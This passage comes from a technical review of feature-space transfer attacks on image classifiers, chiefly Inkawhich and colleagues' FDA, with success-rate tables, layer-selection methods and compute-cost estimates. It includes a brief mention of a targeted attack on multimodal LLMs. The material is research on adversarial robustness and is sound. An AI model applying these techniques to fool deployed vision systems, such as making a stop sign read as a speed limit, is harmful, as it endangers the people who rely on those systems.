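In practice, the attack doesn't maximise the probability $g$ directly. It minimises the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log g$ when the desired answer is "yes". Let $z$ be the auxiliary classifier's score before the sigmoid function $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. The two gradients are

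$$\nabla_{x'}\, g = g(1-g)\,\nabla_{x'} z, \qquad \nabla_{x'}(-\log g) = -(1-g)\,\nabla_{x'} z$$

At the start of an attack, $g$ is usually close to zero, because the image doesn't look like the target class. The gradient of $g$ is then close to zero, while the gradient of $-\log g$ is almost at its largest. Both gradients shrink toward zero as $g$ approaches 1.

### Tests with ten target classes

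Training auxiliary classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every layer would have taken a lot of compute, so Inkawhich and colleagues first picked ten classes at random, including goose, bulldog, cannon and parachute. They attacked validation images from these classes, targeting each of the other nine classes in turn. The victim models were still 1,000-class classifiers. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each result comes from at most 4,500 attacks.

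DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were each used as the surrogate against the other two. The surrogate and the target both had to classify the original image correctly. The budget was 16/255, and all the attacks, including the baselines, ran for ten iterations with steps of a tenth of the budget. The baselines were the Activation Attack, the momentum attack on cross-entropy, and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps from a random starting point near the image.

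The table gives the results for the displacement version at the best layer of each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Targeted success rate, average over victims | Lead over the best baseline on one victim |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 34% | 32 points (ResNet-50) |
| ResNet-50 | 18% | 17 points (DenseNet-121) |
| VGG-19 | 2.3% | 2 points (ResNet-50) |

All three versions of FDA had higher targeted success rates than the baselines. Of the three, the displacement version did best and the plain version worst. Although the plain version reached the target class more often than the Activation Attack, it often had a lower overall error rate. This suggests that the auxiliary classifier helps by giving the perturbation a better direction, since the Activation Attack already changes the victim's prediction often enough.

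VGG-19 is a poor surrogate even for FDA. To find out why, Inkawhich and colleagues also trained auxiliary classifiers on the victims' layers, which an attacker couldn't do. They measured the feature disruption at each layer, $g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x')) - g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x))$, with $f_L$ now taken from the victim. Attacks generated with VGG-19 raised the average probability of the target class by at most about 40 percentage points at any layer of a victim, compared with a maximum of about 80 points for the other two surrogates. The attacks from VGG-19 thus changed the victim's intermediate features less, well before the final prediction.

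### Tests with all 1,000 classes

Inkawhich and colleagues then trained 1,000 auxiliary classifiers at one layer of DenseNet-121 and another 1,000 at one layer of ResNet-50. They dropped VGG-19 as a surrogate because of its earlier results. Each image now had a random target class, and they averaged the results over four random sets of 10,000 images. The standard deviation was below 1% for every figure. These are the targeted success rates:

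| Attack | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA, plain | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA, minus true class | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA, with displacement | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, plain FDA succeeded about eight times as often as the momentum attack, and the displacement version succeeded 14 times as often. The displacement version averaged 30% from DenseNet-121 and 20% from ResNet-50, compared with 34% and 18% in the first test, so the ten classes in that test were not unusually easy.

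The two added terms affect the errors differently. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, subtracting the true class raised the error rate from 64.3% to 91.9%, but the share of errors that hit the target class fell from 28% to 25%. Displacement raised the error rate less, to 81.7%, but increased that share to 38%. For the momentum attack, the share was 5%.

This test did not include the Activation Attack, but in the earlier experiments its targeted success rate for the same pair of networks stayed below 3%, even with a slightly larger budget. Changing the distance measure raised the rate to at most 6.1%, so training auxiliary classifiers brought a much larger gain.

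Some of this gain may come from the extra data. The Activation Attack used 20 labelled images per class, while FDA used the whole ImageNet training set, which the victim models had also trained on. The same NeurIPS referee thought this made the comparison with output-space attacks unfair, because those attacks need only the trained surrogate. Training the auxiliary classifiers on 20 images per class would have shown how much the data contributed, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not try this.

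Running only ten iterations also weakened the momentum baseline. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) note this problem with early output-space attacks in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*.

FDA's success rate also depends on the set-up. In their second paper, Inkawhich and colleagues retested the displacement version at a single layer, with 75,000 attacks for each pair of networks. The success rate was 20.4% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, down from 30.9%, and 19.4% in the other direction, down from 24.3%. The momentum attack's rates hardly changed, at 2.3% and 3.0%, so harder images are an unlikely explanation for the drop. The new tests used larger steps and smaller auxiliary classifiers with convolutional layers. They also used a different layer of DenseNet-121 but the same layer of ResNet-50, so the choice of layer can't explain the whole drop. Even so, FDA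 succeeded at least six times as often as the ten-step momentum attack.

### Why a weight of one millionth can matter

Adding the displacement term raised the success rate from 18.1% to 30.9%, although the term looks too small to have any effect. If the feature map moves by a distance equal to its original size, the fraction is 1 and the term adds 0.000001 to the objective. Inkawhich and colleagues say only that moving far from the starting point "may intuitively help". Their formulas suggest a more specific explanation, but it is an inference they did not test.

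With $D$ for the displacement, the gradient of the full loss is

$$-(1-g)\,\nabla_{x'} z \;-\; \eta\,\nabla_{x'} D$$

The first part fades as the auxiliary classifier becomes certain, but the second doesn't, because once the feature map has begun to move, the gradient of the distance with respect to the map has the same length however far the map has moved.

Suppose that $\nabla_{x'} z$ and $\nabla_{x'} D$ are equally large. The first part is then 500,000 times larger than the second when $g$ is 0.5, and 1,000 times larger when $g$ is 0.999. The two are equal when $1-g$ falls to one millionth, at a score $z$ of about 13.8. Above that score, the displacement term mostly sets the direction. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, $g$ rounds to exactly 1 when $z$ passes about 17, and the first part becomes zero.

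The whole gradient is tiny by this stage, but the momentum loop normalises each gradient, so one that is a million times smaller counts just as much.

The direction of the displacement term's gradient may also help. The distance grows fastest when the feature map keeps moving in the same direction, and earlier iterations moved it towards the target class. The displacement term would then keep pushing the map that way after the auxiliary classifier stops giving a useful gradient. The term for the true class may help less because, under cross-entropy, its gradient also fades once the auxiliary classifier assigns the true class a probability near zero.

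The published measurements only partly support this explanation. Inkawhich and colleagues report that single-layer FDA makes intermediate feature maps look like the target class with "nearly 100% probability", so the auxiliary classifiers saturate. But "nearly 100%" could mean 99.9%, and the displacement term would still be negligible at that level unless its gradient were much larger than that of $z$. They do not report the scores or the gradient sizes. In the second paper, their search for the best weight again gave $10^{-6}$ for DenseNet-121 but gave $10^{-5}$ for ResNet-50.

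Displacement can also work as an attack on its own. In their first paper, Inkawhich and colleagues tried three untargeted attacks on VGG-19, using DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 as surrogates. The first lowers the probability of the true class, $g_{L,y}(f_L(x'))$. The second also rewards displacement, and the third rewards only displacement, so it needs no auxiliary classifier. At the best layer, the second attack caused an average error rate of 37% with a budget of 4/255 and 79% with 8/255, which was 9 and 27 points above the best output-space baseline. The first attack often did worse than the untargeted momentum attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, displacement alone did best by a small margin, so the auxiliary classifiers did not help untargeted attacks from this network.

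## Which layers to attack, and attacking several at once

Inkawhich and colleagues found the best layer of each surrogate with a layer sweep, in which they ran the same attack from one layer after another and plotted the success rate against depth. The success rate depends heavily on the layer, so an attacker needs a way to choose one without testing on the victim.

### Where the success rate peaks

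Inkawhich and colleagues ran their first sweeps with the Activation Attack and later swept three ImageNet networks with FDA. The table gives the best layer in each sweep, with layers counted from the input.

| Attack | Data | Surrogate | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | last of 58 dense layers |
| Activation | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 9th of 16 convolutional layers |
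| Activation | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 18th of 58 dense layers |
| FDA | ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 42nd of 58 dense layers |
| FDA | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 12th of 16 blocks |
| FDA | ImageNet | VGG-19 | 14th of 16 convolutional layers |

Inkawhich and colleagues number only the layers they sampled, and their numbering changed between papers. "Layer 7" of DenseNet-121 is the 18th dense layer in their key for the Activation Attack, but the 42nd in the FDA paper.

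FDA transfers best from a layer about three-quarters of the way through DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, and from an even later one in VGG-19, although people often say that middle layers transfer best. Success falls off at earlier and later layers. Inkawhich and colleagues found that FDA from early layers often makes the victim misclassify the image, but rarely as the target class. The change grows as it passes through the victim's layers, but it doesn't lead to any particular class.

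The best layer to attack also depends on the loss. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack worked best at a layer less than a third of the way into DenseNet-121, while FDA worked best at a much later one. However, the Activation Attack's targeted success rate was low at every layer, so its best layer is less certain.

The best layer to attack may also depend on how many classes the model was trained on. On a DenseNet-121 trained on ten classes, the Activation Attack worked best at the last dense layer. When Inkawhich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000, the best layer for FDA moved from the 12th block to the 14th. Fewer classes went with a later best layer in both cases, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

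### Choosing a layer without the victim

In the sweeps by Inkawhich and colleagues, changing the victim raised or lowered the curve of attack success by layer but barely changed its shape. An attacker can therefore find the best layer using two models of their own, one as the surrogate and the other as a stand-in for the victim. They can then attack the real victim from the same layer without first sending it any test images.

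Inkawhich and colleagues used this procedure for a version of FDA that attacks up to five layers at once. They chose the layers of ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in, then attacked three other networks without searching again. Going from one layer to five roughly doubled the targeted success rate on each network, from 19.4% to 38.6% on DenseNet-121, from 13.6% to 31.0% on VGG-16, from 17.1% to 29.7% on ResNet-152 and from 7.1% to 15.1% on MobileNetV2. The chosen layers therefore transfer well, although a separate search for each victim might have found better ones.

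Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, went further and chose the layer from the surrogate alone. Their method starts from an altered image $x'$ that some other attack has already produced. At a chosen layer $L$, that attack has moved the feature map by $\Delta' = f_L(x') - f_L(x)$. The method makes a new image $x''$, whose feature map has moved by $\Delta''$, and minimises

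$$J = -\,\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

The dot product is largest when the new image moves the features far in the old direction. Huang and colleagues measured the ratio $\|\Delta''\| / \|\Delta'\|$ at every layer of the surrogate. Attacking some layers produces a clear peak in this ratio, and the rule is to attack the latest layer for which this happens.

They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with four networks, using each as the surrogate against the other three, and with two starting attacks. It picked the best layer in 19 of 24 cases. All five misses came with GoogLeNet as the surrogate. There, the best layer was number 3 for every victim when the momentum attack was the starting point, but 7, 8 or 9, depending on the victim, with another attack. Even in these cases, the layer the rule picked was only a little worse than the best one. In the worst case, the victim classified 58.3% of the images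 correctly, against 51.0% with the best layer.

These results measure misclassification, so they do not show that the rule works for targeted attacks. Huang and colleagues also seem to have found the rule using the same networks they tested it on. Still, GoogLeNet is a useful exception to the claim that the victim does not affect the choice of layer.

### From shared features to private ones

The usual explanation for the peak is that networks trained on the same task learn similar features up to some depth and different features beyond it. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of the intermediate-level attack, aimed to attack the latest layer whose features other models still share.

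Inkawhich and colleagues describe early and middle layers as building task-specific features, which any network needs to tell the classes apart. Later layers adapt these features to the network's own classifier, which makes them model-specific. An attack from too early a layer acts before the network has formed its concepts of the classes, and one from too late a layer depends on details that other networks lack. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that attack success peaks where the features change from task-specific to model-specific.

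They offer four kinds of evidence. The most direct compares the auxiliary classifiers at a layer with the surrogate's own output. For ten classes, they took the scores of the ten auxiliary classifiers and turned them into probabilities $a_c$ with a softmax. They did the same with the surrogate's logits for those classes, giving $b_c$, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_c a_c \log \frac{a_c}{b_c}$$

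This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Averaged over 500 images, agreement was poor in the early layers and good in the last ones. It was still fairly low at the best layer for transfer and rose sharply just after it.

Feature disruption, the rise in an auxiliary classifier's probability for the target class, shows which layers an attack affects. Attacks from an early layer disrupted the early layers most, and the effect faded with depth. Attacks from the last layers, including the momentum attack on the output, strongly disrupted the end of the surrogate but not necessarily the end of the victim. Attacks from the best layer strongly disrupted features throughout both networks.

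Class separability is harder to measure. Inkawhich and colleagues ran FDA in very small steps and counted the steps until an auxiliary classifier assigned a class 99.9% probability. They subtracted the average count for the image's own class from the average for other classes. A large difference means the classes are well separated. DenseNet-121, the best surrogate, generally had the largest differences, and VGG-19, the worst, had much smaller ones.

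Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's score, provide a fourth kind of evidence. In the early layers of DenseNet-121, the auxiliary classifiers responded to large areas of the image. Around the best layers for transfer, they began to respond to the same small regions as the final output.

### How far the evidence goes

All four kinds of evidence are correlations. Inkawhich and colleagues knew where the success rate peaked, then found other quantities that change near the same depth or rank the surrogates in the same order as success does. Other things also change with depth, including the size of the feature map and probably the accuracy of the auxiliary classifiers. A weak classifier would disagree with the output even if the layer's features were specific to one network. The hypothesis also defines the turning point by the peak, so testing it requires an independent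 measure of how much two networks share their features at each layer.

In the earlier study of the Activation Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues had already found that the best layers had well-separated classes, but that the layer with the greatest separation was not always the best. Attacks on the best layers also tended to change the images less overall but move them further along the two directions in which the original images varied most. The researchers said that none of these results was conclusive, but they thought such measurements could help an attacker guess a good layer without a sweep.

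Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test, and they offer a different explanation. Their loss pushes the features in one fixed direction, which in effect treats the boundary between classes as flat. For the surrogate, this approximation becomes more accurate at deeper layers because fewer nonlinear operations remain before the output, and it is exact at the last layer. But they argue that the boundary shared by many networks is probably still curved there, so the attack fits the surrogate too closely.

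To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of a ResNet-18. One version had a nonlinear activation function after each added layer, and the other had none. In the version with activations, the attack's success on other networks fell more slowly over the last layers, as the explanation predicts. The added nonlinearity also made the attack weaker from earlier layers.

Huang and colleagues tested a second factor, the direction the attack follows, by changing the starting image. The direction of an ordinary attack on the surrogate is a poor guide to the best direction for transfer in early layers, but a better one in later layers. When they started from an image optimised to fool all four networks, attacks from the early layers improved the most, so early layers are weak in this method partly because of the direction it follows.

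Neither experiment rules out shared features, and neither used a targeted attack. FDA also places a nonlinear auxiliary classifier on top of the layer, so it doesn't assume a flat boundary. Linearity may therefore explain less of its curve.

Later comparisons of whole methods add little evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits, and they attribute this to different architectures sharing more of the meaning in those features. But the methods differ in more than the layer they attack, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis but is not a test of it.

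### Adding layers and the output

If a single layer gives only part of what the victim needs to see, an attacker can ask for the target class at several layers at once. Inkawhich and colleagues extended FDA in this way. For a set $\mathcal{L}$ of $N$ layers, the full objective is

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{L \in \mathcal{L}} \Big[\, g_{L,y^*}(f_L(x')) + \eta\, D_L(x') \Big] + \gamma \log p_{y^*}(x')$$

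The terms in square brackets come from the single-layer attack, where $D_L$ denotes the displacement. The last term is the surrogate's own cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so maximising it pushes the surrogate's output towards the target class. Its weight $\gamma$ is $10^{-4}$, and all layers have equal weight.

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers with a greedy search on 200 images that they kept out of the main tests.

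1. Attack from each candidate layer alone and keep the best one.
2. Add each remaining layer in turn and keep the one that helps most.
3. Repeat until further layers stop helping, which happened at five.

A greedy search takes 60 trials to select five layers from the 14 candidates in ResNet-50, while testing every set of up to five would take 3,472. However, the greedy search can miss a set whose layers work well only together.

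The table shows targeted success rates with and without the cross-entropy term. The momentum attack on the output alone scored no more than 3% in either direction.

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Same, plus cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Same, plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
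| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

With ResNet-50 as the source model, attacking four more layers adds 19 points to the single-layer attack, and adding a cross-entropy term instead adds 21. Doing both adds 38.5, almost the sum of the two, so they seem to fix different problems. The cross-entropy term takes far less compute than the extra layers because it needs no additional auxiliary classifiers.

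With DenseNet-121 as the source model, the gains overlap. Four more layers add 24 points and cross-entropy adds 17, but together they add only 30. The search chose the 36th dense layer first, then the 18th, 28th, 50th and 16th. The 50th is close to the output, and adding it raised the success rate from 22.2% to 43.7%. With cross-entropy already in the objective, the same layer added less than 8 points. A late layer and the output term therefore seem to provide much of the same benefit. In ResNet-50, the search chose no layer beyond the 13th of 16 blocks, so cross-entropy could add more.

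The search found the 50th layer surprisingly late. A layer that adds 21 points should stand out even on 200 images, but the search first picked two layers that together added less than 2 points. The 50th layer may help only in combination with the others, or the sample may have been too small to rank the layers reliably. Inkawhich and colleagues do not report the success rates from the search itself.

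These results suggest that late features, though model-specific and poor at transferring by themselves, can help steer an attack that has already changed the features that models share. The output is the most model-specific part of the network, and attacking it alone rarely works in ten steps, but adding it to an attack on a single middle layer about doubles the success rate.

Some of the results still fit the hypothesis. With one layer of ResNet-50, cross-entropy multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on ResNet-152, which belongs to the same family, but by only 1.8 on VGG-16. It lowered the success rate on victims that had learned only 15 broad classes. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that these victims' class boundaries differ too much from the surrogate's for its output to be a useful guide.

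### Losing the target class in the last layers

Inkawhich and colleagues added cross-entropy because the auxiliary classifiers at the best layer agree poorly with the surrogate's output, so an auxiliary classifier can classify an image as the target class when the surrogate does not. They had taken this poor agreement as a sign that the layer's features are not specific to the surrogate.

Measurements of feature disruption on 5,000 images for each attack show this happening. Single-layer FDA raised the probability of the target class to nearly 1 in the surrogate's middle layers, and raised it by less in the victim's middle layers. The disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers of both networks. The later layers evidently use the features differently from the auxiliary classifier, so some of the feature changes that raised the classifier's target probability have no effect on them.

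Adding the second layer the search chose, which is nearer the input, raised disruption in the early layers, and adding the fourth, which is nearer the output, raised it in the later layers. The cross-entropy term mainly affected disruption near the end of the network. With ResNet-50 as the victim, single-layer FDA caused about the same disruption with and without the term until the last three layers, where adding the term increased it.

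This is stronger evidence than the layer sweeps, because Inkawhich and colleagues changed one part of the attack and observed the effect. But disruption in the last layers is nearly the same as the victim predicting the target class, so a rise there partly reflects the higher success rate. Disruption in the middle layers stayed the same, which is more informative because it suggests that the output term did not work by making the middle features more convincing.

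In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, adding cross-entropy to the single-layer attack lowered the victim's error rate from 90.3% to 84.4% but raised the share of errors that hit the target class from 21% to 48%. With five layers and cross-entropy, the share was 64%. The victim was already misclassifying most of the images, and adding cross-entropy and more layers mainly changed which wrong class it predicted.

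The small weight of the cross-entropy term may matter less than it seems, for the same reason as with displacement. If the gradients of the different scores are about the same size, cross-entropy outweighs a single auxiliary classifier once that classifier's probability for the target class passes about 99.99%. The attack might therefore change the middle features first and then correct the output, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not measure the gradients during an attack.

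### One surrogate with several layers, or several surrogates

Attacking several surrogates at once is another way to make a perturbation less specific to one network. Inkawhich and colleagues compared adding layers to FDA with adding networks to an ensemble, one at a time, up to five of each. The ensemble started with FDA's surrogate, followed by DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The ensemble attack applied the momentum attack to the networks' outputs, weighted equally.

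FDA did better in almost every comparison, and by a wide margin, although it used the features of only one network. The ensemble improved most when it gained a network from the victim's family. Adding VGG-19 sharply raised its success rate against VGG-16, and adding ResNet-101 and ResNet-34 helped most against ResNet-50. This choice of networks favoured the ensemble, because an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on having a network from the same family.

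All the attacks ran for only ten steps, which favoured FDA. The comparison therefore shows that one surrogate with auxiliary classifiers beats several without them when attacks run for few steps. Inkawhich and colleagues left combining the two approaches to later work.

In another test, they used a longer run of 200 iterations per attack, starting from random noise instead of a photograph and setting no perturbation budget. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, projected gradient descent on the output made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 10.1% of the images. FDA with cross-entropy did so for 46.9% with one layer and 65.8% with four. Feature-space losses can therefore keep their advantage in a longer run, but this was a different task because the attack didn't have to preserve a photograph.

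The perturbations are also a good starting point for an attacker who can query the victim model. Inkawhich and colleagues used FDA's direction to guide a method that estimates the victim's gradient from its outputs. When FDA used five layers of ResNet-50 and cross-entropy, the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 57.9% without queries to 70.5% with 100 and 92.9% with 2,000. The same method guided by the momentum attack reached only 14.9% with 2,000 queries.

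### Layers in vision transformers

All the networks in these layer studies are convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes them through a series of similar blocks, along with an extra vector called the class token, which collects information about the whole image. The final classifier normally uses only the class token from the last block.

In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) turned one transformer into a set of classifiers by applying its final classifier to the class token of every block. Their attack raises the loss at all the blocks together, which avoids the search for the best layer that they saw as a drawback of FDA. Their attacks were untargeted, and attacking all the blocks transferred much better than attacking only the last one.

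In the DeiT transformers that Naseer and colleagues used, the final classifier had almost zero accuracy on the class tokens of the first six blocks. Training had used only the last block's class token, so the earlier blocks were never trained to produce tokens that this classifier could classify. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained a small module for each block to adapt its output to the classifier. This raised the accuracy of the intermediate blocks and improved transfer further. Unlike FDA's auxiliary classifiers, each module handles all the classes.

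The benefit of attacking several depths thus seems to extend beyond convolutional networks, at least for untargeted attacks. This doesn't show that transformers have the same turning point from shared to private features. Other studies reach different conclusions about how much transformers have in common with other networks. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) found that attacks made on transformers could transfer to convolutional networks, and suggests that the two learn more similar features than one might expect.

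*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports less favourable results for large image models that had learned general features without class labels. The attacks altered images to push those features as far as possible from their original values. They worked very well on the model that supplied the gradients but rarely transferred to others. Transfer was more likely, though still inconsistent, between models of different sizes with the same kind of training. The features that two models share may therefore depend on how the models were trained as well as on layer depth.

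Recent attacks on transformers also choose layers automatically. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a targeted attack on multimodal large language models. According to the paper, matching only the final layer's summary of the target image misses local detail and limits transfer. The attack computes a gradient for each candidate layer in several surrogates and uses the consistency of these gradients to choose intermediate layers, while avoiding neighbouring layers that carry much the same information.

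## What the auxiliary classifiers cost

Attacking more layers makes FDA more successful but requires more auxiliary classifiers. Critics say training them takes too much computation, while Inkawhich and colleagues say it takes little. Neither FDA paper reports a training time, but both describe the classifiers in enough detail to estimate the computation needed.

### How many classifiers an attack needs

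An auxiliary classifier works for one surrogate, one layer and one class, so the total is

$$\text{classifiers} = \text{surrogates} \times \text{layers} \times \text{classes}$$

In their first FDA paper, Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers for ten classes at each of 38 layers across three surrogates, 380 classifiers in total. Covering all 1,000 classes would have taken 38,000, which they call "expensive". They did so only at one layer of DenseNet-121 and one of ResNet-50, which took 2,000 classifiers. The five-layer attack in the second paper used the same two surrogates and drew its targets from all 1,000 classes, which takes 10,000 classifiers.

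The same classifiers work against any number of victims, but each new surrogate needs its own set. Even a second ResNet-50 with different weights needs one, because separately trained networks don't store the same feature in the same channel. For the second paper, Inkawhich and colleagues trained three more ResNet-50s on 15, 15 and 20 broad classes. Covering every class at five layers of these networks takes another 250 classifiers. An FDA attack using five surrogates at once would need 25,000 classifiers to cover all of ImageNet, whereas an output-space attack using the same five needs none.

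Choosing the layers increases the number of classifiers needed. To find the best five of ResNet-50's 14 candidate layers, an attacker needs classifiers at all 14, although the final attack uses only five of those layers. Anyone who uses the same ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 can skip this step by using the layers that Inkawhich and colleagues published.

Training also takes labelled images. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, roughly 1,300 per class. In the later recipe, half of each batch comes from the target class, so each classifier draws 256,000 images from that class and uses each of its 1,300 photographs about 200 times. The other half comes from the rest of ImageNet, and these images need only be labelled as not showing the target class. An attacker interested in one class might therefore manage with about a thousand photographs of it and a large number of other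 images, though Inkawhich and colleagues did not test smaller sets. An attacker who trained their own surrogate already has this data, but one who downloaded a trained network may not.

### Parameters and storage

The two FDA papers use very different classifiers. Take a feature map with 1,024 channels and 14 by 14 positions, which is what the best single layer gives in both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 for an ordinary 224-pixel image. It holds 200,704 activations. In the first paper, every activation connects to each of 200 neurons, so the number of parameters, including 401 biases, is

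$$200{,}704 \times 200 + 200 \times 200 + 200 + 401 \approx 40.2 \text{ million}$$

Nearly all of them are in the first layer.

The later design has two convolutional layers, each with 128 filters that cover 3 by 3 positions. After each one, a pooling step halves the height and width of the map, rounding down, so 14 becomes 7 and then 3. A final linear layer turns the remaining 128 × 3 × 3 activations into one score. With 257 biases, this gives

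$$1{,}024 \times 128 \times 9 + 128 \times 128 \times 9 + 128 \times 9 + 257 \approx 1.33 \text{ million}$$

| Design | Parameters for one class | Storage for one class | Storage for 1,000 classes at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (first paper) | 40.2 million | 161 MB | 161 GB |
| Convolutional (second paper) | 1.33 million | 5.3 MB | 5.3 GB |

The storage figures assume 32-bit numbers. The first paper calls its classifiers small, but each one is bigger than the whole network whose features it uses, since ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters. A classifier of the second design is small, at about a twentieth of the size of ResNet-50. A full set for five layers of ResNet-50 takes about 22 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

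The later classifier has fewer parameters than the fully connected one, which solved the storage problem but did not reduce the computation needed for training. A convolutional filter reuses the same weights at every position, so the later classifier needs about 240 million multiplications per image, six times as many as the fully connected one.

### Training compute

Most of the training cost comes from the surrogate, which has to turn every training image into a feature map before the auxiliary classifier can learn from it. With 8,000 batches of 64 images, each classifier in the later recipe needs 512,000 feature maps. Five layers and 1,000 classes make 5,000 classifiers, and if they share nothing, the surrogate has to process

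$$5{,}000 \times 512{,}000 = 2.56 \text{ billion images}$$

That is about 2,000 forward passes over the ImageNet training set. A common recipe trains a ResNet-50 from scratch in 90 passes, each of which takes about three times as much compute because it also runs backward. The auxiliary classifiers therefore take about seven times as much compute as training their surrogate.

For one class the picture is quite different. Five classifiers need 2.56 million feature maps, or two passes over ImageNet.

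The only measured time in this literature is for attacking, not training. Zhao and colleagues report about three seconds per image for 300 iterations, in batches of 20 on an NVIDIA Tesla P100. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, each iteration takes as long as three, and the card ran the equivalent of 300 forward passes a second. At that speed, computing the feature maps at five layers would take 2.4 hours for one class and 99 days for all 1,000. These estimates are rough. They may be too high because Zhao and colleagues used 299-pixel images, which take longer to process than the usual 224-pixel ones, and because a newer card would be faster. They may be too low because they leave out the time to load the images.

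### When the training pays for itself

FDA spends compute on training but then attacks for only ten iterations, while Zhao and colleagues ran their output-space attacks for 300. The shorter attack saves 290 iterations per image, or 870 forward passes. Five classifiers for one class therefore cost as much compute as the attacker saves on

$$\frac{5 \times 512{,}000}{290 \times 3} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ images}$$

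The same arithmetic gives the break-even point for other cases:

| Classes and layers | Classifiers | Forward passes | Time on one P100 | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class, 1 layer | 1 | 512,000 | 28 minutes | 590 |
| 1 class, 5 layers | 5 | 2.56 million | 2.4 hours | 2,900 |
| 10 classes, 5 layers | 50 | 25.6 million | 24 hours | 29,000 |
| 1,000 classes, 5 layers | 5,000 | 2.56 billion | 99 days | 2.9 million |

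The table leaves out the compute used by the auxiliary classifiers and the compute saved by cutting the surrogate off after the chosen layer. At the 12th block of ResNet-50, cutting saves about 25% of a forward pass and training the convolutional classifier adds about 12%, so the actual compute is a little lower than the table shows.

Other assumptions change the break-even point more. An attacker who has to search all 14 candidate layers of ResNet-50 for their one class needs 14 classifiers and breaks even at about 8,200 images instead of 2,900. If FDA instead needs 200 iterations, as in the test that started from random noise, it saves only 100 iterations per image and breaks even at about 8,500 images.

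These comparisons cover only compute. If one of the two attacks reaches the target class more often, an attacker may prefer it at any of these levels of compute.

Research experiments fall far below the break-even point. The second FDA paper ran 75,000 attacks for each pair of networks, or about 75 per class. With four victims for each surrogate, that makes about 300 per class. A benchmark like this needs classifiers for every class but uses each one only a few hundred times, which is about the least efficient way to use FDA.

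### Whether the cost matters

Gao and colleagues complain that FDA's separate classifiers for each target class lead to "expensive computation costs". They give no figures, and they wrongly extend the complaint to the Activation Attack, which trains no classifiers. Their main comparison also leaves out FDA, so it doesn't show how much success an attacker gives up by not training the classifiers.

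Zhao and colleagues call FDA "resource-intensive" because it needs both model training and large amounts of labelled data. Inkawhich and colleagues had not released their code, so Zhao and colleagues compared their own attacks with the published figures for images without a perturbation budget instead of retraining the classifiers. Researchers have difficulty checking a method when they must train thousands of classifiers to reproduce it, though this may not matter to an attacker.

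*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) groups auxiliary classifiers with generators, which are networks that learn to produce the perturbation directly. It argues that training either takes prohibitively long when there are very many target classes, so it works only with attacks that require no training. The same four researchers are more careful in *Everywhere Attack*, where they describe FDA's classifier as "light-weight" and apply the word "prohibitive" only to generators. Both papers limit the time spent training generators by testing on ten target classes. FDA would also have been practical with ten classes, since it would have needed 50 classifiers for five layers, but neither paper includes it in its main tests.

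In response to this objection, Inkawhich and colleagues argue in their first paper that a real attacker would probably care about only a few pairs of source and target classes. In their second, they describe each classifier as "individually very inexpensive to train", and they add in the appendix that all the classifiers can be trained in parallel.

The argument about few classes is the best of these. Someone who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign doesn't need classifiers for unrelated classes. The estimate for one class and five layers is 2.4 hours on a card from 2016, which is hardly prohibitive. The critics are right when an attacker or a researcher wants any of 1,000 classes on demand. Much of the disagreement comes from one side estimating the compute for a single class and the other estimating it for all of ImageNet.

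Training the auxiliary classifiers in parallel helps less than it seems to. Using 100 cards cuts the training time from 99 days to about one, but the total compute stays the same. Attacks on the output can also run in parallel, because each image is attacked independently.

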